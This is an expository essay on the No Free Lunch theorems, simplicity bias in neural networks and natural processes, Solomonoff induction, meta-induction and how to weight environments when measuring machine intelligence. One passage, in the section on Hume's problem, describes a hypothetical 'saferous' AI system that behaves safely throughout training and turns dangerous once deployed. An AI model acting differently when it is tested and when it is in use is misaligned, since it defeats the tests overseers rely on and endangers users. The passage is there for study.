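| RNA folding | sequences of 55 letters | folded shapes | under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Model of a biological clock | 15 parameters | rises and falls of a chemical | 2% | 0.31 |
| Financial trading model | random price movements | series of buy and sell signals | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Rules for plant growth | strings of symbols | branching shapes | 3% | 0.13 |
| Random matrix | strings of 32 bits | strings of 32 bits | under 0.1% | no link to complexity |

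The matrix is the exception. It strongly favors some outputs, but not the simple ones, because its 1,024 entries are random and take a long description. This shows that a process can be far from uniform and still give no advantage to simplicity.

The limit requires common outputs to be simple, but simple outputs can still be rare. Complex outputs can also be more common as a group than simple ones, because there are so many more of them. The result still assumes equal weights, but on the inputs instead of the outputs. That is a reasonable model of random mutation, but a poor one of an engineer who chooses the inputs on purpose.

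Researchers have since found the same tendency elsewhere. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures, neural networks and dynamical systems among the examples. But *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that nobody has yet determined which systems show it. Dingle and colleagues also left open how many of the patterns scientists study come from simple processes.

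### What the success of neural networks implies

A neural network's inductive biases are evidence about the world only when combined with how well the network predicts real data. A learner's average performance depends on how well its biases match the problems it is given, so if a network with known biases predicts real data well, the data must fit those biases to some degree.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured such a preference in a case small enough to analyze. There are 2^128 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which of these functions it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Drawing the random weights from a wider range weakened this preference, which let the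 researchers test how the change affected learning.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors than those with the weak one. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as the No Free Lunch theorem predicts.

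The strength of the preference matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. There are about 2^10 functions with a complexity of 10 bits and 2^30 with a complexity of 30 bits. If each function has a weight of 2^−K, where K is its complexity, both groups have the same total weight. If each has a weight of 2^(−K/2), the totals are 2^5 and 2^15, so the complex group has 1,024 times as much weight. Even in the network with the weak preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

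The pattern was similar with real images. Weakening the preference raised the error rate on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). When Mingard and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strong preference shrank. Real images therefore seem to be relatively simple, although these networks were too large for the exact analysis that was possible with seven bits.

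Language models also assign higher probability to simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, and the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce repetitive sequences, so this bias comes partly from the design of the network.

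*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) separated the effect of a network's design from the effect of its training. The experiment used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, which allows 2^75,958 different networks. The researchers used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate the typical performance of networks that classify all the training images correctly without having been trained.

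For the smallest design, a typical network that fitted 30 handwritten digits got 28.5% of new ones right, and one that fitted 600 got 75.0%. If every way of labeling the new images counted equally, the expected score would be 10%, because there are ten digits. Weighting all networks equally is thus very different from weighting all functions equally, in a way that suits handwritten digits. Networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors, did better still, reaching 58.7% with 30 digits and 88.5% with 600. The gap between trained and typical networks mostly narrowed with more data in the other designs too, and on pictures of clothing. The networks were small, and their weights were restricted to two values, unlike those of ordinary networks.

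Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem shows simple models predict well because they are simple. Classical learning theory does show that a learner restricted to a small class of models will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. But recent explanations of neural networks rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model the network ends up with. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling this property "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about which models are better. Their objection doesn't affect the experimental results, but it means that the fit between networks and data still needs an explanation beyond calling the models simple.

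### Ciphers, opponents and problems without clues

Some real problems have no pattern that a learner can use, even though they are simple in Kolmogorov's sense. Lin and colleagues mention cryptography, which aims to produce data that look random. A cipher can expand a 256-bit key into a billion bits. A short program containing the key can print those bits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. But if the cipher is good, nobody without the key can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, and bzip2 can't compress the bits.

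Compressing a dataset therefore proves that it has structure, but failing to compress it doesn't prove that it has none. Ciphers are also awkward for a weighting of 2^−K, which gives an encrypted file as much weight as an equally complex file whose pattern is easy to see. Dingle and colleagues had to exclude processes of this type from their prediction because the complexity estimates would be wrong.

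Opponents cause a different difficulty, because they can remove a pattern once a learner uses it. Suppose a spam filter blocks messages that mention lotteries, and the senders notice and write about parcels instead. A weighting is supposed to be set before the learner starts, but here the problems depend on what the learner does. These environments still have patterns, since the senders have habits too. But a filter tested on old spam can look much better than it will be next month.

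Other problems are easy to state but hard to solve even without an opponent. In a parity problem, the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. If the label depends on three bits out of 20, there are 1,140 possible triples. When the bits are random, a learner that has found two of the right three still can't predict the label better than chance, so it can't improve step by step. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) identifies this lack of partial clues as the main obstacle for neural networks. It also describes recent work showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are so strongly biased toward simple functions that it is possible to build noisy datasets on which they fail to learn.

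Needle-in-a-haystack functions pose the same difficulty in search, where there is less evidence about real problems. Sroka's experiment with testing orders, for example, used artificial functions, so it can't show which search problems people face.

### Which datasets do people collect?

People are selective about the data they collect and publish. A hospital records blood pressure because doctors expect it to predict something. A researcher who finds no relation between inputs and labels may never publish the data. Benchmark designers select further, since a test on which every method performs at chance is little help in comparing them. The datasets in these experiments are therefore probably more regular than the problems people could have recorded.

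Selection could not explain the compression results if the world were really uniform. If collectors in such a world had examined a billion datasets per second since the Big Bang, they would have seen about 4 × 10^26, and their chance of finding even one they could shorten by 100 bits would be less than 0.1%. The Amazon reviews compress to over three billion fewer bits than their shuffled version. If people produced the patterns themselves, for instance by writing reviews in English, then people are a source of regularity in the world. Selection can still easily exaggerate how regular the remaining problems are.

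Selection can also work against simple solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* points out that the hard problems in machine learning took evolution millions of years and have puzzled engineers for decades, so someone would probably have found a trivial solution if one existed. A simple rule that appears to solve such a problem is more likely to be a shortcut, which works on the test data but fails in a somewhat different setting. For example, a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them might miss a cow on a beach. The paper recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, but accepts Occam's razor as a sensible policy in general.

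An intelligence test built from popular benchmarks would therefore favor simplicity to a different degree than one built from unsolved research problems, even though both draw on the real world.

### Why the evidence doesn't pick out one weighting

Real problems are not uniformly distributed, beyond reasonable doubt. Many of them seem to share usable patterns, though there are exceptions such as ciphers, and it is somewhat uncertain how well the tested datasets represent other problems. The claim that real problems follow one particular weighting does not hold up.

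The natural processes don't all fit the same weighting. In the trading model, ten more bits of estimated complexity lower the limit on an output's probability by a factor of 64. For RNA the factor is about 9, and for the plants about 2.5. Some of this variation may come from how Dingle and colleagues estimated complexity, since compression methods only approximate it. That imprecision also means the results can't confirm an exact rule such as 2^−K.

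Which problems are simple also depends on the learner. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out many short algorithms that would predict well. The success of transformers shows that many real problems are simple for transformers, but these needn't be the problems with the shortest programs on some reference machine.

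Even if we knew exactly how often each problem occurs, we would not know which notion of simplicity is correct. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any weighting amounts to a preference for simplicity under some description language. If each problem of weight w is given a code of about log₂(1/w) bits, the most heavily weighted problems have the shortest descriptions, as chess does on the machine built to favor it. The claim that the world favors simplicity can therefore be wrong only once someone has chosen the language.

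Even with the language fixed, we still couldn't test most of the prediction. Under a weighting of 2^−K, a particular problem with a complexity of 60 bits should turn up about once in 10^18 draws. Nobody can collect that many problems, and it isn't clear what would count as one problem. For example, all the world's spam could be a single problem, or each message could be a separate one.

A designer can thus reject weightings that treat all rearrangements of a problem alike, at least as descriptions of the problems people have met so far. Many other weightings remain, and they can rank agents differently. In the earlier example with two agents and two environments, agent A scores higher than agent B when the first environment has more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the weight. Evidence that only narrowed this weight to between 30% and 70% would rule out more than half of the possible weights without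 determining which agent is better.

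## Can past success justify the weights without circular reasoning?

Past success alone can't justify a weighting, because the conclusions people draw from it also depend on the weights they started with. It can support narrower claims, such as that a method will do nearly as well as the best one available.

### Hume's problem

The world has had a lot of usable structure so far, and a designer might favor regular environments for that reason. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald present the argument in two parts. Logic can't justify the expectation, because a world could be regular until today and irregular afterward without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that relying on the past has always worked is itself relying on the past. They see the No Free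 Lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the first part, about logic.

Suppose a lever has paid on each of its first 100 pulls. One hypothesis is that it always pays, and another is that it pays 100 times and then never again. Both predicted all 100 payments, so the ratio of their weights is the same as it was before the first pull. If an agent started by giving the first hypothesis 1,000 times the weight of the second, it still does. Another 900 payments would eliminate the second hypothesis but not the hypothesis that the lever pays exactly 1,000 times.

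Even if we knew that the future will resemble the past, someone would still have to choose in which respects, a point that *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) credits to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Goodman's best-known example to AI safety. They define "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout a system's training and ends when people start using it, every safe response in training is also saferous. A system that learned to be saferous would pass every test and then become dangerous.

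*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that if the No Free Lunch theorems made general learning futile, they would contradict our experience. This refutes the claim that learning has never succeeded, but it doesn't answer Hume's question of why past experience is a guide to the future.

### Two scientists

Wolpert illustrates the tie between cross-validation and anti-cross-validation with two scientists who have the same list of favorite learning methods. The first uses the method that did best in tests, and the second uses the one that did worst. Each scientist's procedure, including the tests, is a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, so the learning theorem applies to that procedure as well as to the methods on the list.

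Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, considers a list of only two methods. For every unseen case, the majority method predicts the label that was more common in the data, and the anti-majority method predicts the less common one. Suppose the data are three cases, all labeled 1. If the scientists test the methods by holding back one case at a time, the majority method is always right and the anti-majority method is always wrong. The first scientist therefore predicts 1 for all unseen cases, and the second predicts 0. If seven of ten unseen cases are 0, the first scientist makes seven mistakes and the second makes three.

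In this example, the two scientists' error rates always add up to 1, so under any weighting of problems where the second scientist does better than a coin toss, the first does worse than a coin toss.

It would be circular for the first scientist to defend cross-validation by citing its excellent record, because choosing a rule by its record is what cross-validation does. The second scientist could defend anti-cross-validation just as consistently, since it selects the rule with the worst record and its own record is the worst.

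Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, which prefers theories that fit data collected after someone proposed them. Researchers debate whether to favor smooth functions or short programs, but he says nobody debates the assumption behind cross-validation, and nobody has managed to express it as a weighting. Contests that rank learning methods on hidden test data depend on the same assumption. A designer would also rely on it if they chose weights for an intelligence score by checking which had best predicted the later success of AI systems.

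### Learning from earlier problems

A learner that has solved many problems might use them to find out what problems are usually like. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this runs into the same difficulty. Suppose each problem is a function that gives one of k labels to each of n inputs, so there are k^n possible problems. A learner will face N problems in a row and has seen the complete solutions of the first m. Then:

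- k^((N−m)n) sequences of problems agree with everything the learner has seen.
- Each of the k^n possible problems comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

Suppose a pharmacist tries the same three mixtures against five diseases in a row, and only mixture 3 works against the first four. Each disease can be any of the eight possible problems, so there are 8^5 = 32,768 possible sequences. Eight of these match the first four results, one for each possible fifth problem. If all sequences count equally, four results of "0, 0, 1" give no reason to expect a fifth.

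The proof reuses the basic counting argument, with the position in the sequence as the input and the whole problem found there as a single label. The same count applies to sequences of sequences. The result shows that expecting mixture 3 to work again requires some preference among sequences that the earlier diseases didn't supply. That expectation could still be reasonable, because the result assumes equal weights at each level.

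The earlier example with 19 numbers shows how hard it is to do without such a preference. The line f(x) = x and a cubic both fit the known values at 4, 8 and 11, but nearly everyone prefers the line. Learning theory seems to offer a reason, because its guarantees apply to small families of functions. There are only 361 straight lines (19 slopes times 19 starting values), but 130,321 polynomials up to degree three.

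But Ebtekar and colleagues point to another family of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. One member of this family fits the three points, as does one of the lines, but the two functions disagree at all 16 other inputs. The right family to learn from is whichever one contains the true function. The second family looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues chose it after seeing the data, but a learner that already preferred it for some other reason would find the lines just as odd.

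### Can evolution supply the preference?

Perhaps people prefer the line because evolution favored ancestors who guessed well. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with a model. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers, and there are no mutations. Each day there is one input x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

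If the population starts with all functions equally common, one creature in 19 survives each day, so one in 6,859 is left after three days. All the survivors would pass another test on 4, 8 or 11. But if the fourth input is 0, only one in 19 of them survives, the same share as on the first day, so selection on the earlier inputs has not improved the population's chances on new ones.

A small initial bias greatly changes the result. Suppose 1% of the creatures start with f(x) = x and the rest have functions picked evenly from the full set. After three days, the 1% make up about 98.6% of the survivors, and about 98.7% of the population survives the fourth day. If the favored 1% had started with the cubic instead, they would also make up about 98.6% of the survivors after three days, but fewer than one in 1,000 of those survivors would survive the fourth day, because the cubic gives 9 at input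 0.

Selection can thus greatly strengthen a preference, but it needs one to start with. Ebtekar and colleagues think that life started with one, because molecules can form simple computing machines, which makes functions with simple circuits more common than others. This history may well be correct, and it explains how creatures came to have a useful preference. But it doesn't show that the preference will stay useful, since a rival history with the cubic would look the same until the fourth day.

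### Following the best method available

*Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (Schurz, 2023) defends an answer to Hume from the book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). Although no method is certain to predict well, a predictor that can watch other methods and rely on those that have done best can be certain to do nearly as well as the best of them in the long run. Schurz calls this *meta-induction* because it applies induction to methods instead of events.

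Copying the current leader isn't enough. Suppose two methods, A and B, take turns being right, so B earns a point in odd rounds and A in even rounds. A follower copies whichever method is ahead and picks A when they are tied. In round 1 it copies A, and B earns the point. In round 2 it copies B, and A earns it. The scores are then tied again, so the pattern repeats. After 100 rounds A and B have 50 points each, and the follower has none.

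Schurz's preferred version averages the predictions of all available methods, giving more weight to those that have done better. In the example, it would earn close to half a point per round in the long run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a guarantee for a similar average under a logarithmic penalty. If a method starts with weight w, the average's total penalty is at most log₂(1/w) bits above that method's on any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent. With four methods and equal starting weights, the average's total penalty is at most 2 bits above the best method's.

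This guarantee doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so it avoids the circularity Hume identified. It seems to contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, but Schurz replies that the theorem's long-run tie between prediction methods depends on the uniform weighting, which gives a total probability of zero to the endless sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, and Schurz argues that intelligent prediction has a chance only in these.

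Meta-induction loses a little accuracy in the short run, before there is enough evidence to tell which methods are good. Schurz considers this acceptable because meta-induction does well where the world is regular and avoids large losses where it isn't.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics but thinks it proves less than claimed. If all sequences count equally, meta-induction's average loss is still the same as any other method's. Its advantage is "head-to-head", meaning it appears only when one compares two methods on the same sequence. Suppose a method gains 10 points over its rival on one problem and loses 0.1 on each of 100 others. The totals are equal, but the method's largest shortfall is 0.1 and its rival's is 10. Wolpert argues that under the usual rules of decision theory, which compare expected results, this difference is no reason to prefer either method.

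That conclusion again depends on the weights. Someone with a uniform weighting has no reason to prefer one method over another, but someone who doesn't know what weighting to use may reasonably want to limit the largest shortfall. Wolpert's objection about practice seems stronger. Scientists compare only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them, while the guarantee applies to a predictor that adjusts after every result.

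Schurz agrees that anti-cross-validation wins under some weightings, but replies that the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. If the first of the two scientists could see the second's predictions and include them in the average, the first would soon catch up. The guarantee doesn't cover an excellent method that nobody has thought of.

Wolpert and Schurz disagree about what a prior is. A uniform prior over patterns makes every sequence of results equally likely, so after nine successes in nine trials the chance of a tenth is still 1/2. A uniform prior over frequencies makes every long-run success rate equally likely, which raises the chance to 10/11 by Laplace's rule. Wolpert attributes the second prior to Schurz and objects that statistical physics succeeds with the first. Schurz denies favoring either and replies that these priors describe a person's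 beliefs before any evidence, not physical frequencies. If so, the success of statistical physics can't show which prior someone should have before learning any physics.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question whether learning needs a general assumption about the world. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a logical slip in Hume's argument. Every inference from experience requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all require the same one, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that everyone has the same mother. A pharmacist relies on assumptions about drugs and an astronomer on assumptions about orbits, and neither has to assume that nature as a whole is uniform.

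The No Free Lunch theorems treat a learning method as a rule that takes only data as input, but many standard methods also take a model, which states the user's assumptions. Bayesian learning, for example, can't produce an answer until the user supplies a prior. We can then ask how good the method is relative to the model.

Suppose a pharmacist believes that the problem "0, 0, 1" has a 30% probability and that each of the other seven has 10%. Mixture 3 then has a 60% chance of working, and mixtures 1 and 2 each have 40%. Anyone who accepts these probabilities and wants the best chance of success on the first test should start with mixture 3. A rule that picks the mixture least likely to work would do worse by the pharmacist's own standards than one that picks the most likely, even though the two rules tie when all problems count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against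 anti-cross-validation in the same way.

This justification isn't circular, because it doesn't include the claim that the 30% is correct. But the model now needs justifying. If the pharmacist defends the 30% with earlier trials, that defense requires its own assumptions, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this regress and cite the philosopher Samir Okasha's view that it is less troubling than Hume's circle. They add that it is closer to how research works. A critic of the pharmacist would question a particular trial or dose, and a further test might settle the matter.

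### Failure without any weighting

Most of the negative results so far depend on equal weights, which critics can reject. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves negative results without any weighting. A learner watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each bit before seeing it. In the simplest case, it succeeds if it makes only a finite number of mistakes.

Every method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. On each of these sequences, the method's predictions determine every bit after its last mistake, so the beginning up to that mistake fixes the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite beginnings. The method fails on the uncountably many other sequences.

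There is also no best method. For any method and any sequence on which it fails, a new method can predict that sequence for as long as the data match it, then use the old method's predictions after the first mismatch. The new method succeeds on that sequence and wherever the old one did. Every method also has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite and succeeds only on sequences where the original fails.

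If a method may make infinitely many mistakes, as long as their share falls to zero, then each method succeeds on uncountably many sequences. Belot shows that, for each method, these sequences still form a *meagre* set, which mathematicians treat as negligibly small. Suppose two players take turns adding a block of bits to a sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting infinite sequence out of it. A similar conclusion holds, under a stricter technical definition, when both the learner and the sequence must be computable.

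These results rule out a universal method more firmly than any average could, but they don't show that a learner will probably fail, because a countable set can have all of the weight. Someone who expects to meet only sequences that a computer can produce, which are countable, can ignore the rest. Belot's conclusion that learners face difficult choices still holds in that case, because no computable method succeeds on all computable sequences.

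### Simplicity relative to what one already knows

Schurz compares a predictor only with methods that are accessible to it. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this idea to Solomonoff induction with access to the observer's existing information, which they call the *vantage point*. A method is accessible if a short program can retrieve or build it from there. Their Theorem 3 gives the exact limit on a rival's lead:

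L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) − I^p(q : x) + c

- x is the sequence of bits to predict.
- q is the information in the observer's vantage point.
- p is a rival's program, including any data stored in it, and μ_p is the predictor it runs.
- M^q is Solomonoff induction with access to q.
- L is a predictor's total logarithmic penalty on x.
- I^q(p : x) is the information about x that p adds for someone who already has q. It is the number of bits by which p shortens the description of x.
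- c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine.

In words, a rival can beat Solomonoff induction by at most the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the observer lacks, minus the information that the observer has and the rival lacks, plus a constant.

The proof is short:

1. The rival's lead is the logarithm of the probability it gives x, divided by the probability M^q gives x.
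2. Solomonoff induction with access to p can run the rival's program, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. The lead is therefore at most the lead of M^p over M^q, plus that constant.
3. Now compare both with a predictor that has p and q. Its lead over M^q is what p adds to q, and its lead over M^p is what q adds to p. The difference between the two is the limit in the theorem.

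For example, suppose x is the results of 1,000 matches next season, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the rival's program contains the first 100 results. The rival can then lead by at most about 100 bits plus the constant. Adding a million unrelated random bits to the program leaves this limit about the same, whereas a guarantee based on program length alone would allow a lead of a million bits.

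A second theorem limits how much better a newly created rival can be. If a program of r bits generates the rival, using coin tosses and the information in q, then on average the rival contains at most about r additional bits of information about the data. A 200-bit program can't reliably produce a rival that leads by 10,000 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no realistic alternative is much better than Solomonoff induction. To apply this to human engineers, they assume that all physical processes, including those in the brain, are computable.

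Like the simpler guarantee for short programs, the theorem holds for any data, so it doesn't rely on past regularity and doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. It also requires unlimited computing time and a logarithmic penalty. If the score is the number of mistakes, some sequence makes Solomonoff induction get every bit wrong. On the first 1,000 bits of that sequence, at least one of the rules "always predict 0" and "always predict 1" would get 500 or more right. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such a sequence unnatural because no computer could generate it, but they have no general bound for penalties other than the logarithmic one.

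Their theory also shows that how a predictor should use past data depends on its goal. Suppose the past is a long run of 0s. If the goal is a low total penalty over the past and future together, the predictor has to become nearly certain of another 0, or it would fall far behind the rule "always 0". If the past is only background information and the penalties start now, the predictor has to give a 1 some fixed probability, however long the run was, because a rival that predicts a 1 now might also be accessible.

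### Sterkenburg's doubts

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction deserves to be called universal, starting from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Another program can then predict this sequence perfectly, while the original predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step. Therefore, no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence.

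Solomonoff induction avoids Putnam's argument only because it isn't computable. A computer can approximate its predictions but can't determine how close an approximation is, and a later approximation can be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who stops and uses the current approximation has a computable predictor, so the argument applies again.

Some researchers treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of reference machine and time limit, so the advice doesn't rule out any computable method. He recommends examining each method's own inductive bias instead.

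Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds on every computable sequence because it gives every candidate some weight above zero. Sterkenburg therefore sees no clear role in this guarantee for Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity. But the weights do affect how long success takes. By the bound he gives for averages, the predictor can lose at most 2 bits more than a candidate with a weight of 1/4, but up to 40 bits more than one with a weight of 2^−40. Preferring short programs therefore means choosing which candidates to learn quickly, and other weights would make other candidates quick to learn.

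Ebtekar and colleagues partly agree. They accept that no computer can run their predictor but still consider it a useful benchmark. For example, if an image classifier recognizes water birds by the water behind them, one can ask whether even an ideal predictor would do the same given the same data. If it would, the fault lies in the data, not the algorithm. Since nobody can run the ideal predictor, the answer would usually have to come from theory or an approximation.

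### What a designer can say about the weights

Suppose a designer scores agents on two environments and gives the first one 70% of the weight, because 70% of the jobs people gave to AI systems over the past ten years resembled it. Agent A from the earlier example then ranks above agent B. But if only 30% of future jobs resemble the first environment, B should rank above A. The record of the past ten years is consistent with either future, so it doesn't prove that 70% is the right weight.

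Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer permits the conditional claim that A does better than B for anyone whose jobs come in these proportions. This claim requires no forecast. If the designer publishes the results for each environment, a user with different jobs can change the weights and recalculate.

Schurz's answer lets the designer go further if people can check the score's predictions. The designer could use each of several weightings to forecast which systems will do better on next month's jobs, then combine the forecasts according to each weighting's past accuracy. In the long run, the combination would forecast nearly as well as the best of those weightings. This would still not show that any of them measures intelligence, because nobody observes the correct intelligence ranking at the end of the month. It would also provide no evidence about weightings the designer left out.

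Whatever weights the designer chooses, Belot's results rule out the claim that the top-scoring agent learns everything that any agent can learn.

The designer could also measure each environment's complexity relative to a published collection of information, as Ebtekar and colleagues do. Suppose the rules of a game take 1,000 bits to write out, but a 50-bit command retrieves them from the collection. Under weights of 2^−K, access to the collection multiplies the game's weight by about 2^950. A collection from 1960 would give very different weights from one made today. The designer could truthfully say the weights favor environments easy to describe with current knowledge.

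But Theorem 3 doesn't show that those environments should count for more. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a vantage point limits which predictors people can build, but not which environments they will meet. Tomorrow, an AI system could face an environment that takes a million bits to describe today.

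## Can a measure of intelligence avoid choosing weights?

A measure of intelligence can avoid weights, but it is useful only if someone chooses some environments to leave out. Several methods compare agents without a weighted sum, but they leave nearly all agents tied or unranked when every environment is allowed.

### The worst result

A worst-case score is an agent's lowest performance in any environment on a list. It suits someone who wants a guarantee, such as an engineer who designs a bridge for the heaviest load it will have to carry rather than the average one.

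The score is useless when taken over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter note that these include a "hell", where the reward is always 0, and a "heaven", where it is always 1. Every agent's worst result is therefore 0 and its best result is 1.

One repair is to measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in each environment and score it by the largest shortfall. No agent falls short in hell, because nothing better is possible there. But for any agent that makes no random choices, there is an environment where its first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Every such agent therefore has a largest shortfall of 1, the maximum.

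A shorter list of environments can separate agents. In the game of ten pulls on two levers, if the list contains only the three stable machines with at least one paying lever, the sensible agent's worst result is 9, the random agent's is 5 and the contrary agent's is 0. If the list instead contains the machine that rewards switching and the one that rewards repeating, the sensible and contrary agents each have a worst result of 5, while the random agent expects 5.5 on both machines and ranks first.

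The choice of which environments to include matters even more for a worst-case score than for a weighted sum, because a single unusual environment can determine an agent's worst-case score but barely changes a sum if its weight is tiny.

### Better everywhere

One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it.

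On the four stable lever machines, the sensible agent dominates the random one, which dominates the contrary one. All three score the same when both levers give a reward or neither does. On the other two machines, the sensible agent scores highest and the contrary one lowest. This ranking holds under any weights, as long as every machine has a positive weight.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. This sounds like a distinction, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal there, even one that does nothing. Their proof gives each agent a "buddy environment" that defends it against a supposedly dominant rival:

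1. If the rival does better somewhere, the two agents must at some point choose different actions after the same history.
2. The buddy environment reproduces that history, with the same observations and rewards.
3. It then pays 1 forever if the next action is the one the agent would choose, and 0 forever otherwise.
4. The agent beats the rival there, so the rival doesn't dominate it.

The buddy environment is computable even if the agent isn't, because the environment only has to store a finite history and one action. For example, the contrary agent's buddy rewards the first pull, and rewards every pull after that if the second pull is on lever 2. The contrary agent earns 10 there and the sensible agent earns 1. Such environments need only a finite number of internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller sets of environments than the set of all computable ones.

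Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of tests grows. If two agents are equally likely to win each of ten independent tests, the chance that one of them wins all ten is 1 in 512.

Another standard without weights requires an agent to eventually do about as well as possible in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter reviewed several such standards and found that most were trivial, impossible to meet or dependent on the reference machine. The exception requires only that the agent's average shortfall approach zero, which BayesExp achieves and AIXI doesn't. But this standard compares an agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent can pass by entering a trap where rewards are low forever and the best remaining strategy is simple.

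### Head-to-head comparisons

Under the No Free Lunch theorem, optimizers tie on average, but their wins and losses can differ in size. Wolpert and Macready call it a *head-to-head* distinction when one optimizer beats another by some margin on at least one problem and never loses to it by that margin.

The pharmacist's three mixtures are a small example. The table shows how many tests it takes to find a working mixture when testing in each of two fixed orders. If none works, both orders take all three tests.

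| Problem (mixtures 1, 2, 3) | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The totals are equal, but the order 3, 1, 2 wins by two tests on "0, 0, 1" and never loses by more than one. Someone who wants to avoid large losses to a rival would prefer that order.

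By the same comparison, the order 2, 3, 1 beats the order 3, 1, 2, and the order 1, 2, 3 beats the order 2, 3, 1. The comparison therefore can't rank the three optimizers, because they form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

The distinction also depends on the performance measure. If the pharmacist only asks whether an order finds a working mixture within two tests, the order 1, 2, 3 fails on one problem where 3, 1, 2 succeeds, and the reverse happens on another, so neither has an advantage. If the number of tests matters, the comparison treats losing by two tests on one problem as worse than losing by one test on several, so it gives more weight to problems with large margins.

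Wolpert and Macready's example uses three points and three values. They prove that the asymmetry disappears when two optimizers test no points in common, as with two hill climbers that start far apart. They didn't know how common such asymmetries are.

### Free lunches in self-play

Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), found larger differences in *self-play*, where a player trains before a real match. In training, the player tries moves against various replies and sees the payoffs. For the match, it commits to one move, its "champion", and a hostile opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player.

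In their example, the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies, and each of the four combinations has a payoff of either 1/2 or 1. That makes 16 possible payoff tables, all with equal weight. Suppose the player tests both moves against reply 2 and gets 1/2 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. Move 1's worst payoff must then be 1/2. Move 2's worst payoff depends on the untested reply and is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, for an average of 3/4, so move 2 is the better champion.

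Over all 16 tables, a player that picks the move with the higher training payoff averages 11/16, while a player that picks the move with the lower one averages 9/16. The average also depends on what the player tests. A player that tests both replies to move 1, keeps that move if both give a payoff of 1, and otherwise switches to the untested move 2 averages 23/32, slightly more than 11/16.

Wolpert and Macready describe the better player in their proof as doing at least as well on every table, which is true in this example but not in general. If payoffs can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, a move that paid 1 in training may have an untested reply that pays 1/3, while a move that paid 2/3 has no reply that pays less. The player that chooses by training results then does worse on that table, though it still does better on average.

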